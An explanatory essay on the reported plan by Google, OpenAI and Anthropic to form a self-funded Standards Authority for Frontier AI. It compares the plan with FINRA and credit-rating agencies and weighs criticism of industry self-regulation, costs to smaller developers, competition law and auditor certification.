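In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to test the most powerful AI models before release. Under the plan, as TechCentral describes it, developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the tests worked, the United States would require frontier models to pass them before they could be sold there. Independent experts would hold a majority on the body's board, and start-ups and academic projects would be exempt.

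Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued in June for a federal agency with its own power to block unsafe models.

By September the plan no longer included the government. Stan (2026), citing The Information, writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They decided to go ahead on their own. The Authority would reportedly set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke the rules.

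As of early December, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have announced the Authority's launch, though some headlines make it sound as if it already exists. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation on 15 September that work was under way. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the target as the end of 2026 or early 2027. A developer can't yet join the Authority or comply with its standards, and anyone who hears a company claim to do so can ask to see the text of those standards.

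The comparison with FINRA flatters the current plan:

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Mostly from the firms it regulates | Probably from the developers |
| Government role | The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and approves its rules | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers who deal with the public | No known way to compel anyone |
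| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not settled |

Brokers have to comply with FINRA because a firm it expels generally can't go on selling shares to the public, whereas a developer that left the Authority could release its next model immediately. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, as saying that the outcome of voluntary compliance is "only a suggestion, not a standard". He says international bodies on banking and money laundering worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

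### Whether the industry should write its own rules

The case for industry-written rules rests mainly on expertise and speed. Hassabis argues in CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* that funding would have to be large and come mostly from industry to attract the best technical people and pay for enough computing power. Developers also know about failures they haven't published. They could revise a test in weeks, whereas the EU safety chapter's lead drafters suggested reviewing the chapter about every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases. If major models appear every 110 days, six or seven would come out between reviews.

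The argument about speed seems stronger than the one about expertise, since Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has hired leading researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by recruiting quickly and paying much more than the civil service normally does. Developers could pay for good testing through a levy without choosing the tests.

The obvious objection is that developers would act in their own interest. A developer that knows its filter fails in 0.4% of attack campaigns has a reason to argue for a limit of 0.5%, and its rivals' filters may be no better. They could agree on that limit without conspiring, since each could sincerely believe that 0.1% was unrealistic, and the public would have no vote. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards.

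In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Aidan Gomez, the Canadian AI company's chief executive, accuses the largest American developers of forming a "cartel". He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies writing them for everyone else.

Aidan Gomez's best precedent is the credit-rating agencies. In 1975, American regulators needed reliable ratings of bonds and gave three firms official status, without publishing criteria for how others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. The companies whose bonds they rated paid their fees, and the agencies later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Gomez also cites European carmakers, who won an exemption from competition law in 1985 on the ground that modern cars were too complex for just anyone to sell and service.

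Rules can hurt small companies even when nobody intends it. If testing and membership cost $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it, while one with $400 million would spend 5%. Hassabis's exemption for start-ups would help the smallest companies, but not a medium-sized one trying to catch up.

Cohere competes with the companies it criticises, and it came last of the twelve developers in SaferAI's study, with 8%, so a demanding standard would probably require more changes at Cohere than at its rivals. Despite these interests, its chief executive could still be right about the rating agencies. Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, report that he wants the public and governments to lead, in consultation with industry, and that he thinks Amodei's request for looser competition law should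 cause concern.

Competition law matters because an agreement between rivals to slow down can look much like an agreement to restrict supply. Companies can share safety tests without agreeing to slow down. The Authority could publish a test and a passing score, and let each company decide when to release its models. If the companies also want to coordinate release dates, a government could review that request separately and let smaller rivals object.

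The plan to certify auditors worries me more than the plan to write tests. Outsiders can read a published test and say it is too easy, but it is much harder for them to notice that a strict auditor never got a certificate. If the developers run the body that certifies auditors, they will choose who may examine them, which is close to the arrangement that went wrong with the rating agencies. They could reduce the danger by publishing the criteria for certification, accepting anyone who meets them, and letting people who take no money from a developer make the decision.
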